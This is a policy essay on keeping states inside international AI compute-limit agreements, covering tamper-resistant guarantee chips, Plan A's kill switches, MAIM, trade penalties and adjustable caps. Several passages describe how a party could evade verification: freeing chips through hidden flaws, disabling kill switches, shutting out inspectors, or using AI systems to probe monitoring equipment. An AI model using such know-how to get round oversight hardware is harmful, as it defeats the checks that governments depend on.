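A limit on each party's stock of chips reduces how far it could advance its AI after leaving an agreement. Several proposals also arrange in advance for a departing party to lose the benefits of membership or the use of its chips or data centres. No states have adopted any of these for AI, so the evidence consists of arguments and simple models. Each proposal has to keep a government in the agreement even when it believes its survival is at stake, without deterring it from signing in the first place. This is difficult because features that discourage leaving usually discourage signing too.

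### Chips that enforce the limit

In *Part III* of a series of reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" could support an agreement between rivals. Each AI chip would have a guarantee processor beside it, inside a casing that resists tampering. This processor could report what the chip has computed or block computations that the parties have banned.

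If guarantee processors only report, a party that wants to leave can stop reporting and train whatever it likes, and the others can immediately do the same. If the processors enforce common rules, they could, for instance, block training above a compute threshold until the model passes certain safety checks. Changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all the "approvers", probably the major powers, so no government can unilaterally exempt its own chips. A state could still leave by making chips without guarantee processors, but the others would have time to react, especially as no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

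Enforcement therefore works even when a government is frightened, as long as nobody breaks it. But it might fail on one side only. Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw that lets it free many of its chips at once. Its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and the state could keep them restricted by refusing to sign any change. Under a reporting system, the rivals could start racing as soon as they noticed, but here they would first have to break or replace their own hardware. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

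They compare the two kinds of agreement with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two powers, and winning a race is worth *V*. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *f* is the chance that the first side to defect would otherwise win, defecting is worth *V*(1 − *p*)*f*. The agreement is stable if this is below 1. The table applies the formula to several cases.

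| Value of winning (*V*) | Risk of catastrophe (*p*) | Highest *f* at which the agreement is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 30% | 36% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the second row reasonable. A government would then need roughly three-to-one odds of winning to gain by defecting. They also state that once *p* exceeds 1/*V*, the agreement is stable whatever *f* is, but the threshold that follows from their formula is 1 − 1/*V*, which equals 1/*V* only when *V* is 2. In the last row, the risk of 30 per cent is above 1/*V*, yet a government with more than a 36 per cent chance of winning would still defect.

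With reporting alone, *f* should stay close to 50 per cent because the other side can respond quickly. Enforced rules are harder to breach, but a successful breach gives a larger lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect reporting agreements to be more stable in most cases, although a breakdown would immediately make a large stock of unrestricted chips available. The exception is a world where a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they did not find plausible in 2025. Forethought estimates that an intelligence explosion in 2040 could take less than a day, which would be close to that exception, so enforced rules might become the better choice during a long agreement.

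The model assumes that each side expects the other to stay, but it is more informative about frightened governments if one side suspects that the other is about to defect first. In the second row's case, if the first defector would win 70 per cent of the time, defecting first is worth 0.95 and having the rival defect first is worth 0.41. A government should then leave once it thinks there is more than a 9 per cent chance that its rival will go first. If faster detection cuts the first defector's chance of winning to 60 per cent, that threshold rises to 41 per cent. Good monitoring can therefore help to keep a frightened state in the agreement even if it never stops a forbidden computation.

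### Would a major power accept such chips?

A country that is well ahead has less reason to join. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race and the other values are the same as before, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than an equal agreement. The follower would get only 0.27 from racing, so it has a lot to gain from making the agreement more attractive to the leader. Aarne and Petrie suggest such concessions. But a concession that persuades the leader to sign may be too small to keep it in the agreement a few years later if its advantage has grown.

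Both sides would also worry about hidden flaws in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy is for each bloc to build its own guarantee processor and require the two to agree, which might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Another is for each bloc to build the protective casing for the other's chips, since each would want a casing that its rival could not open.

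Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. If they examined one in every thousand finished devices in detail, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. For a batch of 100, the chance falls below 10 per cent. A large illegal training run would need many compromised devices, but stealing a powerful model might take only one.

The rules for updating the chips create a harder problem for two rivals. In the basic design, each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid set locks. A majority of approvers could extend the old rules, so that one government couldn't shut down all the chips by refusing to sign a replacement. But if the United States and China are the only approvers, a majority requires both of them, so either could still force a shutdown. The parties could let either one extend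 the rules alone, but then a government could agree to stricter rules and secretly keep its own chips on the old ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest using signing devices that won't approve two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research. They also propose fallback rules that would always permit small computations, but early versions of the technology probably could not support such rules.

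Older chips would remain outside the system at first. If the world's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, and all new chips had guarantee processors, unrestricted chips would provide about 6 per cent of total compute after two years. If the parties froze chip production instead, the option Forethought leans towards, the unrestricted share would not fall unless they modified or destroyed the old chips. A freeze slows a breakout but also delays the point at which hardware could prevent one.

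### Plan A's mutual destruction of compute

Plan A relies on a threat to destroy data centres. In Forethought's description, the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls these controls "kill switches".

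The arrangement is meant to deter a breach and to remove the overhang if the deal fails anyway. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wanted a breakdown to return the countries roughly to where they were before the deal, so the data centres they had built since then should be destroyed. Each country would keep in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, as many chips as it had before the deal.

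The case for deterrence depends on four premises:

1. Each power can detect a serious breach before it produces a decisive lead.
2. It can then disable the offender's data centres before the offender can protect them.
3. It will do so, even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return.
4. The offender values its data centres more than whatever it could gain before losing them.

If all four hold, neither government gains by cheating.

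Forethought doubts the first premise because even a few days might be too long. An offender could copy its models and research out of the data centres just before losing them, then rebuild with a head start. It might also use millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, so Forethought proposes that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work. A commenter on Forethought's essay thinks it exaggerates how fast progress could be, because extra chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. This is a good reason to doubt that a year's progress would fit into a day, but negotiators can't use it to work out how many days they would have.

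The second premise could fail if an offender prepares by secretly disabling the kill switches or sending troops to guard the data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres, but this would make the data centres harder to defend against anyone else.

### Would the injured party carry out the threat?

Forethought is most concerned about the third premise. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it discourages them from punishing a breach. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep its own and race.

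The values in Aarne and Petrie's model can illustrate this choice. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning after cheating. Racing is then worth 0.6(1 − *p*) to China, where *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. If a world in which both have lost their data centres is worth 0.4, China should carry out the threat only if it thinks *p* is more than one in three. A new Chinese leader who put the risk at 20 per cent would race instead, and the threat would not deter an American president who knew this.

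A larger American head start would make racing less attractive to China, which ought to make China's threat to destroy the data centres more credible. But carrying out the threat would not take away what the United States had already learned, and it would destroy the source of China's near-parity in compute, leaving China with a smaller share of what remained. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 1.75 times as much compute as China in 2040, but ten times as much in cold storage.

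The threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because an offender could otherwise use them to rebuild quickly. Plan A therefore confines these to special zones that the rival can destroy, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy in both countries. Forethought notes that Nvidia's lobbying has already helped remove American export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against a decision like this.

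Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would remove the problem of political will, but it would make every false alarm much more dangerous. If a false alarm had a 1 per cent chance each year of passing every check, the chance of destroying most of both economies by mistake within a decade would be nearly 10 per cent. Few governments would sign an agreement with that risk.

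### Other quarrels and other powers

A government could also use the kill switches for reasons unrelated to AI. The critic in *AI 2040* imagines that China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's, so China might gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. China might fear that an unstable American president would trigger it on impulse. The United States might also be tempted, since its lead in compute would grow if both sides lost everything outside cold storage. The losses would be enormous, but a president who already expected a war might consider them acceptable.

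The arrangement becomes harder to balance when a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither the United States nor China could disable all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to help stop a European breach, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

A Plan A author told the critic that the deal was better than the present situation, but did not address the use of the threat in other disputes. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo accepts about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, and considers every alternative worse. These replies defend the plan as an improvement on an uncontrolled race, but they don't show that a government would carry out the threat, which deterrence depends on.

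The threat of mutual destruction seems weakest when a limit most needs support. A government that expects to lose its independence may accept the loss of its data centres, particularly if it doubts that its rival will carry out the threat. A government that takes the threat seriously also has an obvious reason not to sign.

Aarne and Petrie describe a gentler version, in which each bloc can withdraw the operating licences of the other's chips. The chips would stop working but remain intact, so the parties could switch them back on after settling the dispute. Because this is much less destructive, a government would be more willing to use it against a real breach, but also more tempted to use it in a trade dispute. An agreement could reduce that temptation by requiring several states to approve a shutdown, though this would slow the response.

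### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that major powers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance. In their account, a state that bid aggressively for sole control of advanced AI would face preventive sabotage, which could range from covert interference to military attack. They consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, so each state should expect its rivals to stop such a bid. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

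In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls Plan A's scheme a version of MAIM. The main difference is that Plan A's parties would deliberately put their data centres within each other's reach. Under MAIM, each state has to rely on whatever access it can get, and its rivals have a strong incentive to reduce it.

The blogger thezvi objects in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the regime depends on various assumptions, though it would be "highly not crazy" if they held. At a minimum, a state would have to discover a dangerous project in time, distinguish it from ordinary research, and stop it without starting a wider war. The difficulties with verification already make the first two doubtful. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that the framework is unrealistic and that competition in AI increases the incentive to strike a rival's AI infrastructure first. It recommends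 making AI systems harder to disable, which would make a surprise attack less attractive but would also weaken the threat on which MAIM relies.

MAIM's one real advantage as a restraint on leaving an AI agreement is that it doesn't require a state's consent, so it can't discourage anyone from signing, and a state can't escape it by withdrawing from a treaty. But it is much less reassuring in a crisis. A frightened state that is falling behind may decide to sabotage its rival now, while a frightened state that is ahead may rush to hide or protect its projects. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country with a strong military but weak AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage before it disappears. The threat of sabotage does not solve this problem, which is the commitment problem Powell describes.

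An agreement could at least define what counts as a dangerous bid and give states a way to check for one before they act. The MIRI draft similarly reserves sabotage and force for cases where there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. But judging a particular case would still be difficult, and a mistaken attack could end the agreement and start a war.

### Shared benefits

Governments can also reward countries for staying in an agreement. According to *Introducing Plan A*, countries other than the United States and China would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to advanced AI systems and a share of the resulting wealth. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That may be true at first, but if more countries acquire large stocks of chips during the 2030s, as Forethought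 expects, these benefits could become an important reason for them to stay.

The earlier yearly game gives a rough idea of how much such benefits can do. In that game, an alarmed state broke the limit because it gained 10 and later lost only 8. If membership also brought a benefit worth 0.5 a year, losing it from the following year onwards would add 2 to those losses, just enough to cancel the gain. But if the government thought its survival was at stake and valued leaving at 30, the benefit would have to be worth at least 5.5 a year, more than the 3 a year it gets from mutual restraint. Shared benefits can keep a state in the agreement during a moderate scare, but they are unlikely to keep one that expects to be conquered.

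How the parties share the benefits also affects their incentive to leave. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to put a copy of a leading model on another state's secure chips, so that the state could use it privately but not extract it, and the developer could not take it back. This would reassure a state that feared depending on its rival, which might make joining easier. But a state that left would keep the model and lose nothing. Access that the provider can cancel does more to discourage leaving, but it is a weaker reason to join because the provider could also cancel it during an unrelated dispute.

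One compromise would let members keep the models they already have but make access to later models depend on continued membership. When models are improving quickly, a state that left would soon have outdated models. Under a strict cap that holds capability almost still, its old models would remain nearly as good as the new ones, so the penalty for leaving would be small.

### Trade measures and agreed responses

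The most relevant trade penalty would be to stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to a state that leaves. If everyone else's compute doubled every six months, the compute of a state with no new chips would fall to a quarter of its former level relative to theirs within a year. But the state would keep the chips it already had, and Gan's follower needs at most 12 months to catch up with a frozen leader. A cut-off would therefore do more to discourage a state that wanted a long-term advantage than one that needed only a few months free of the limits.

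The penalty would also affect the main powers unequally. China makes some of its own advanced chips. The United States depends on Taiwan, but Taiwan would be very reluctant to punish the country it relies on for protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could produce frontier chips alone. This would strengthen the penalty for everyone, but the US and Chinese governments would have to give up on the self-sufficiency they now spend heavily to achieve.

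Broader sanctions have a mixed record. Those that returned on Iran in 2025, for example, did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, many countries would have more to lose by joining sanctions against it. Sanctions would threaten smaller members much more, which could make the agreement look like a tool for controlling them.

The remaining parties could instead agree in advance to respond by raising their own cap together. This is a more credible threat than mutual destruction because they would probably want to do it anyway. A prepared response could also take effect on the day a member left, whereas Britain, France and the United States spent three months in 1938 agreeing on a new limit for battleships. But a higher cap brings back some of the danger that led states to sign, so the increase should be no larger than the remaining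 parties need.

These penalties should fall more heavily on a state that leaves to gain an advantage than on one that asks for temporary relief from a real threat. Trade history suggests that governments with several options choose the least burdensome. If leaving means losing shared benefits and using an escalator clause does not, a threatened state has a reason to choose the clause. In the yearly game, a state would give up as much as 8 to use the clause and remain in the agreement. A membership benefit of 0.5 a year raises that to 10, so the parties could demand more for using the clause, which would discourage false alarms without driving out a state that needs it.

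## How would an adjustable AI limit work, step by step?

A fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year as training methods improve, even if every party complies and no new rival appears. An agreement therefore needs a routine procedure for changing the cap in calm times as well as an escalator clause for emergencies.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the parties cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Two years after they sign, a run at the cap produces a model that would have needed 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computation at signing. If the computation needed falls by a factor of six each year, the model would have needed 36 times as much.

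Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate in their draft treaty, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, but other estimates fall outside it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6 when training data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60 when measured by how little compute later developers need to reach a level others have already reached. That may be the more relevant measure for a cap set below the largest existing models.

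Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten for the rate, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between two and 50. The published estimates it collects run from 1.1 to 300. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still found that sources disagreed by an order of magnitude.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After two years, a run at the cap is worth | Cap that would hold capability steady | Time until the cap is twice as loose |
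|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 2.6 times the cap | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 months |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 100 times | 10²⁵ | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 2 months |

The choice of method can matter as much as the data. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability equals *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *b* rises as methods improve. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Their average values, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give a factor of about six. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall. Over two years, these compound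 to 16-fold and 400-fold. A government that wanted a loose cap would argue for Llama 2, so the parties should agree on the method before they need the answer.

These rates also come from years in which training runs were growing quickly, and a cap would stop that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more in larger runs. In one comparison, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If runs stop growing, gains of this kind should stop growing too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need computation for experiments, so restricting it may slow the discovery of new methods.

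But Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the progress, and data can improve under a cap, so the parties should not rely on a slowdown when they set the schedule. They would also need to count the computation used to train any older model that helps to train a new one. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities while using 3 per cent of its computing budget.

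AI systems that do AI research could make any schedule obsolete. In Tadepalli's simulations, research accelerates on its own in 49 per cent of cases, with no growth in chips or human researchers. The share is zero among the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments. A cap would make those shortages worse, so the risk under a cap may be lower than in the simulations.

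Lowering the cap also has a practical limit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that as training becomes more efficient, small, unmonitored clusters become able to train dangerous models. After two years of threefold annual gains, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 81 days instead of two years. To restore the two-year barrier, the parties would have to monitor any cluster of more than about two chips, or even single chips at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. Lowering the cap can therefore preserve a limit for some years, but probably not for decades unless research also slows.

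### Procedures for changing a limit

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has two procedures for change. The parties can *adjust* the timetable for a chemical the treaty already controls. They must first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries voting. An adjustment binds every party without fresh ratification, normally six months after formal notification. An *amendment*, which can add new chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it.

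The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out by 1996. By contrast, the United States did not ratify the Kigali Amendment, which added a group of greenhouse gases, until 2022, six years after the parties adopted it. The adjustments took effect faster partly because industry had found substitutes for the first group of gases. AI companies would have no such substitute for compute if a cap were lowered.

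The two-thirds voting rule would not help the United States and China much, because with only two parties, both would have to agree. They could instead agree on a schedule that continues unless both vote to stop it. For example, the cap could fall by a factor of 1.73 every six months, or threefold a year. If progress were actually sixfold a year, the cap would still loosen in effect, but only twofold a year instead of sixfold. Technical staff could correct the schedule using the medium-sized training runs that inspectors already monitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise recommends using tests of AI models to recalibrate the threshold. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update computation thresholds without the full parliament's approval.

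A standing commission is better suited to unclear facts and unforeseen technical problems. The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission met in private at least twice a year. In 1976 the Soviet Union acknowledged that it was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and the two sides agreed on a new deadline. The commission could not resolve a dispute over a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States raised the issue in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not admit that the radar was a violation until 1989. In 1997 the commission's members agreed on technical criteria to separate permitted from restricted missile defences, but the United States never ratified the agreement. A commission that can only recommend changes has the same weakness as an amendment, because a state can decline to ratify them.

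Scheduled reviews are too slow for adjusting the cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets review conferences three years apart, and in that time a fixed cap would loosen 27-fold at the threefold annual rate and 216-fold at the sixfold rate. Reviews make more sense for questions such as membership or the conditions for ending the agreement.

None of these procedures handles a sudden change in the balance of power very well. A partner that benefits from the change can withhold its consent, and a technical schedule doesn't depend on who is threatened. To respond to such a change, a party needs a right it can use alone, within bounds its partner accepted in advance.

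### An outsider starts a one-gigawatt data centre

Two parties, A and B, hold a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A non-party begins building a one-gigawatt data centre. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of power to chips, the site could run about a million H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 per cent of full speed, it would perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It would reach the cap in 29 days and 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the cap, in 90 days. If cooling and networking doubled the power needed per chip, the 90-day figure would be about 1.6 × 10²⁷. If newer chips did three times as much work per watt, it would be 9.3 × 10²⁷.

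The rules below are an illustration built from the treaties and proposals already described. No government has proposed them in this form.

| Step | Illustrative rule | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Technical staff report within 21 days on the site's power, chips and likely use | The technical agency in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Consultation | The threatened party gives 30 days' notice, with figures and reasons | Article 25 of the Second London naval treaty |
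| Increase | No more than the outsider's estimated capacity, and never above three times the cap; the partner may match it | Articles 21 and 6(2) of the London naval treaties |
| Start | Nobody passes the old cap until the outsider's site has power | None |
| Monitoring | Inspectors approve the code and data first and watch the run | The draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Price | The user later leaves idle as much chip time as it used above the cap | Rosendorff and Milner's costly escape clause |
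| Lapse | The increase ends after 12 months unless a new report supports it | The default in the Iran deal's snapback |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, with the partner free on the same day | The draft's notice period and the Washington naval treaty's exit clause |

Suppose A notices the construction on day 60 and asks for a report. The staff confirm the threat on day 81, and A immediately gives notice of an increase to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A and B use the next 30 days to ask the outsider to join the agreement or accept inspectors. If the outsider agrees to either, A has spent money on preparation but nobody has exceeded the cap.

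If it refuses, the increase becomes available on day 111. On the fastest construction schedule that Finke reports, about four months, the outsider's site has power on day 120. A also has a million chips and has already trained a model up to the old cap, which it could lawfully do at any time. A resumes that run on day 120 and reaches the higher limit 58 days later, on day 178. The outsider completes its 90-day run on day 210. Under the price rule, A must later leave its million chips idle for 58 days, which inspectors can check easily.

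The staff should also estimate how good the outsider's methods are. If the outsider's methods are a year behind and methods improve threefold a year, its 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve only as much as about 10²⁷ FLOP used by A and B. A and B can already train at that level, so the proportionate increase would be close to zero. An estimate of the outsider's methods is much less certain than a count of its chips, particularly if it can use published research.

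When the increase lapses, A loses the right to train above the cap but still has the larger model. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips may run on only a few. The parties should therefore decide before the run where the model may operate, and could restrict it to monitored data centres. They could also do one joint run instead of two, which would create one fewer dangerous model. The cap should return to its scheduled level, not the level before the increase. After a year of threefold cuts, the scheduled level would be 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

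The increase may not be enough. If the outsider builds five more sites of the same size, it could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, six times A's temporary limit. A and B could raise the cap together, but if B refuses, A's remaining lawful option is to withdraw.

### Changing one term at a time

**Who judges the threat.** Letting A judge the threat alone would save 21 days but cause many more false alarms. Suppose 20 large sites start outside the agreement each year and only one is meant for frontier training. If A's analysts flag 90 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of harmless sites, they will flag an average of 0.9 real threats and 1.9 harmless sites a year, so about two thirds of the alarms will be false. If technical staff independently check each alarm with the same accuracy, the false share falls to 19 per cent, but they will also wrongly reject one in ten of the real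 threats flagged.

A government is unlikely to let international staff decide whether it is secure. The staff could instead report only on what the outsider is building, and leave A to decide whether it needs to respond. If they missed the 21-day deadline, A could respond anyway, so B could not block the response by delaying the report.

**How large the increase may be.** Without a ceiling, A could claim a limit of 10²⁸ FLOP and B could match it. Both would then be allowed runs about three times as large as the outsider's. A ceiling prevents this but may be too low. If the outsider has the newer chips, A's largest run would be a third the size of the outsider's. The ceiling also needs a rule that neither party can cite the other's lawful increase as a new threat. Otherwise, three rounds of threefold increases would raise the limit 27-fold.

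**How long the notice lasts.** The right length depends heavily on how quickly the outsider can build.

| Notice before the increase | A finishes, if the outsider builds in four months | A finishes, if the outsider builds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or 30 days | 32 days before the outsider | 32 days before |
| 120 days | 49 days after | 32 days before |
| 365 days | 294 days after | 49 days after |

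Cutting the notice from 30 days to 14 doesn't help A here, because A must wait until the outsider's site has power either way. A three-month consultation, like the one the naval powers held in 1938, would have delayed A by about seven weeks on the faster schedule.

Withdrawal creates a sharper conflict. A wants to be free of the agreement by the time the outsider's site has power. A gives notice on day 81, so it can accept a notice period of at most 39 days if construction takes four months, or 284 days if it takes 12. B may need to build a new data centre to keep up with A after the agreement ends, which would take 120 or 365 days at the outsider's speed. Whether construction is fast or slow, B needs 81 days more notice than A can accept, because A spent that long discovering the site and waiting for the report.

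Letting B start building when A requests the report would reduce the gap to 60 days. Earlier detection could reduce it further, and B would have no gap if it already had enough spare chips. The escalator clause also makes a long notice period easier for A to accept, because A can respond to part of the threat while it waits. The treaty could shorten the notice period to Finke's four months if the staff confirm that the outsider has outgrown the temporary limit, and keep it at 12 months for every other withdrawal. This would give A a reason to submit its evidence, and B would have more warning of a withdrawal that A could not justify.

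### When the suspect is a party

Now suppose there is no outsider, but A suspects B of cheating. The same rules work badly, because B could delay the report, keep training during the consultation period and then claim the right to match A's increase.

How much time A has to respond depends on where B cheats. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would need 289 days to reach the cap and almost two and a half years to reach three times the cap. Even if B had secretly made training three times as efficient, the site would need 289 days to produce what A could get from a run at three times the cap. If A discovered the site on day 90, it would finish its own further training on day 199, after 51 days of reporting and notice and 58 days of training. That would leave three months to spare, so A would have time to insist on an inspection before it responded.

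B could move much faster if it shut monitors out of a declared site with a million chips. It could pass the cap after 29 days and reach three times the cap after 87. A would finish 22 days behind B under the 51-day procedure, and 91 days behind with four months' notice.

Under a better rule, A could respond if B refused to restore monitoring, even without a report on what B was doing. A could begin a run within the cap on the day monitoring stopped. The run would take 29 days to reach the cap, which would give the two governments time to settle the dispute before A exceeded it. If B readmitted inspectors and they found no breach, A would stop at the cap. If B still refused on day 29, A could continue past the cap and keep pace with B.

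B should lose the right to match A's increase while it refuses access, since otherwise refusing would raise B's own limit. A's increase should still have a ceiling and an end date, because B may have shut out the monitors over an unrelated quarrel. If inspectors later confirm a serious breach, A could suspend the cap. Returning to the old limits would then be difficult, because nobody could be sure that B had deleted the models it trained.

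This procedure depends on a fairly high cap. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a million chips could exceed it in 42 minutes, before any consultation could finish. A cap that strict would require chips that stop working when monitoring ends, or far fewer chips held by each party. Even with the higher cap, the parties would need to revise the timetable regularly as computing power grew. Under the 51-day procedure, A needs 109 days in total, which fits within Gan's critical window of 6.89 months. If A had only a third as many chips, the extra training alone would take 174 days, and the total would exceed the window.
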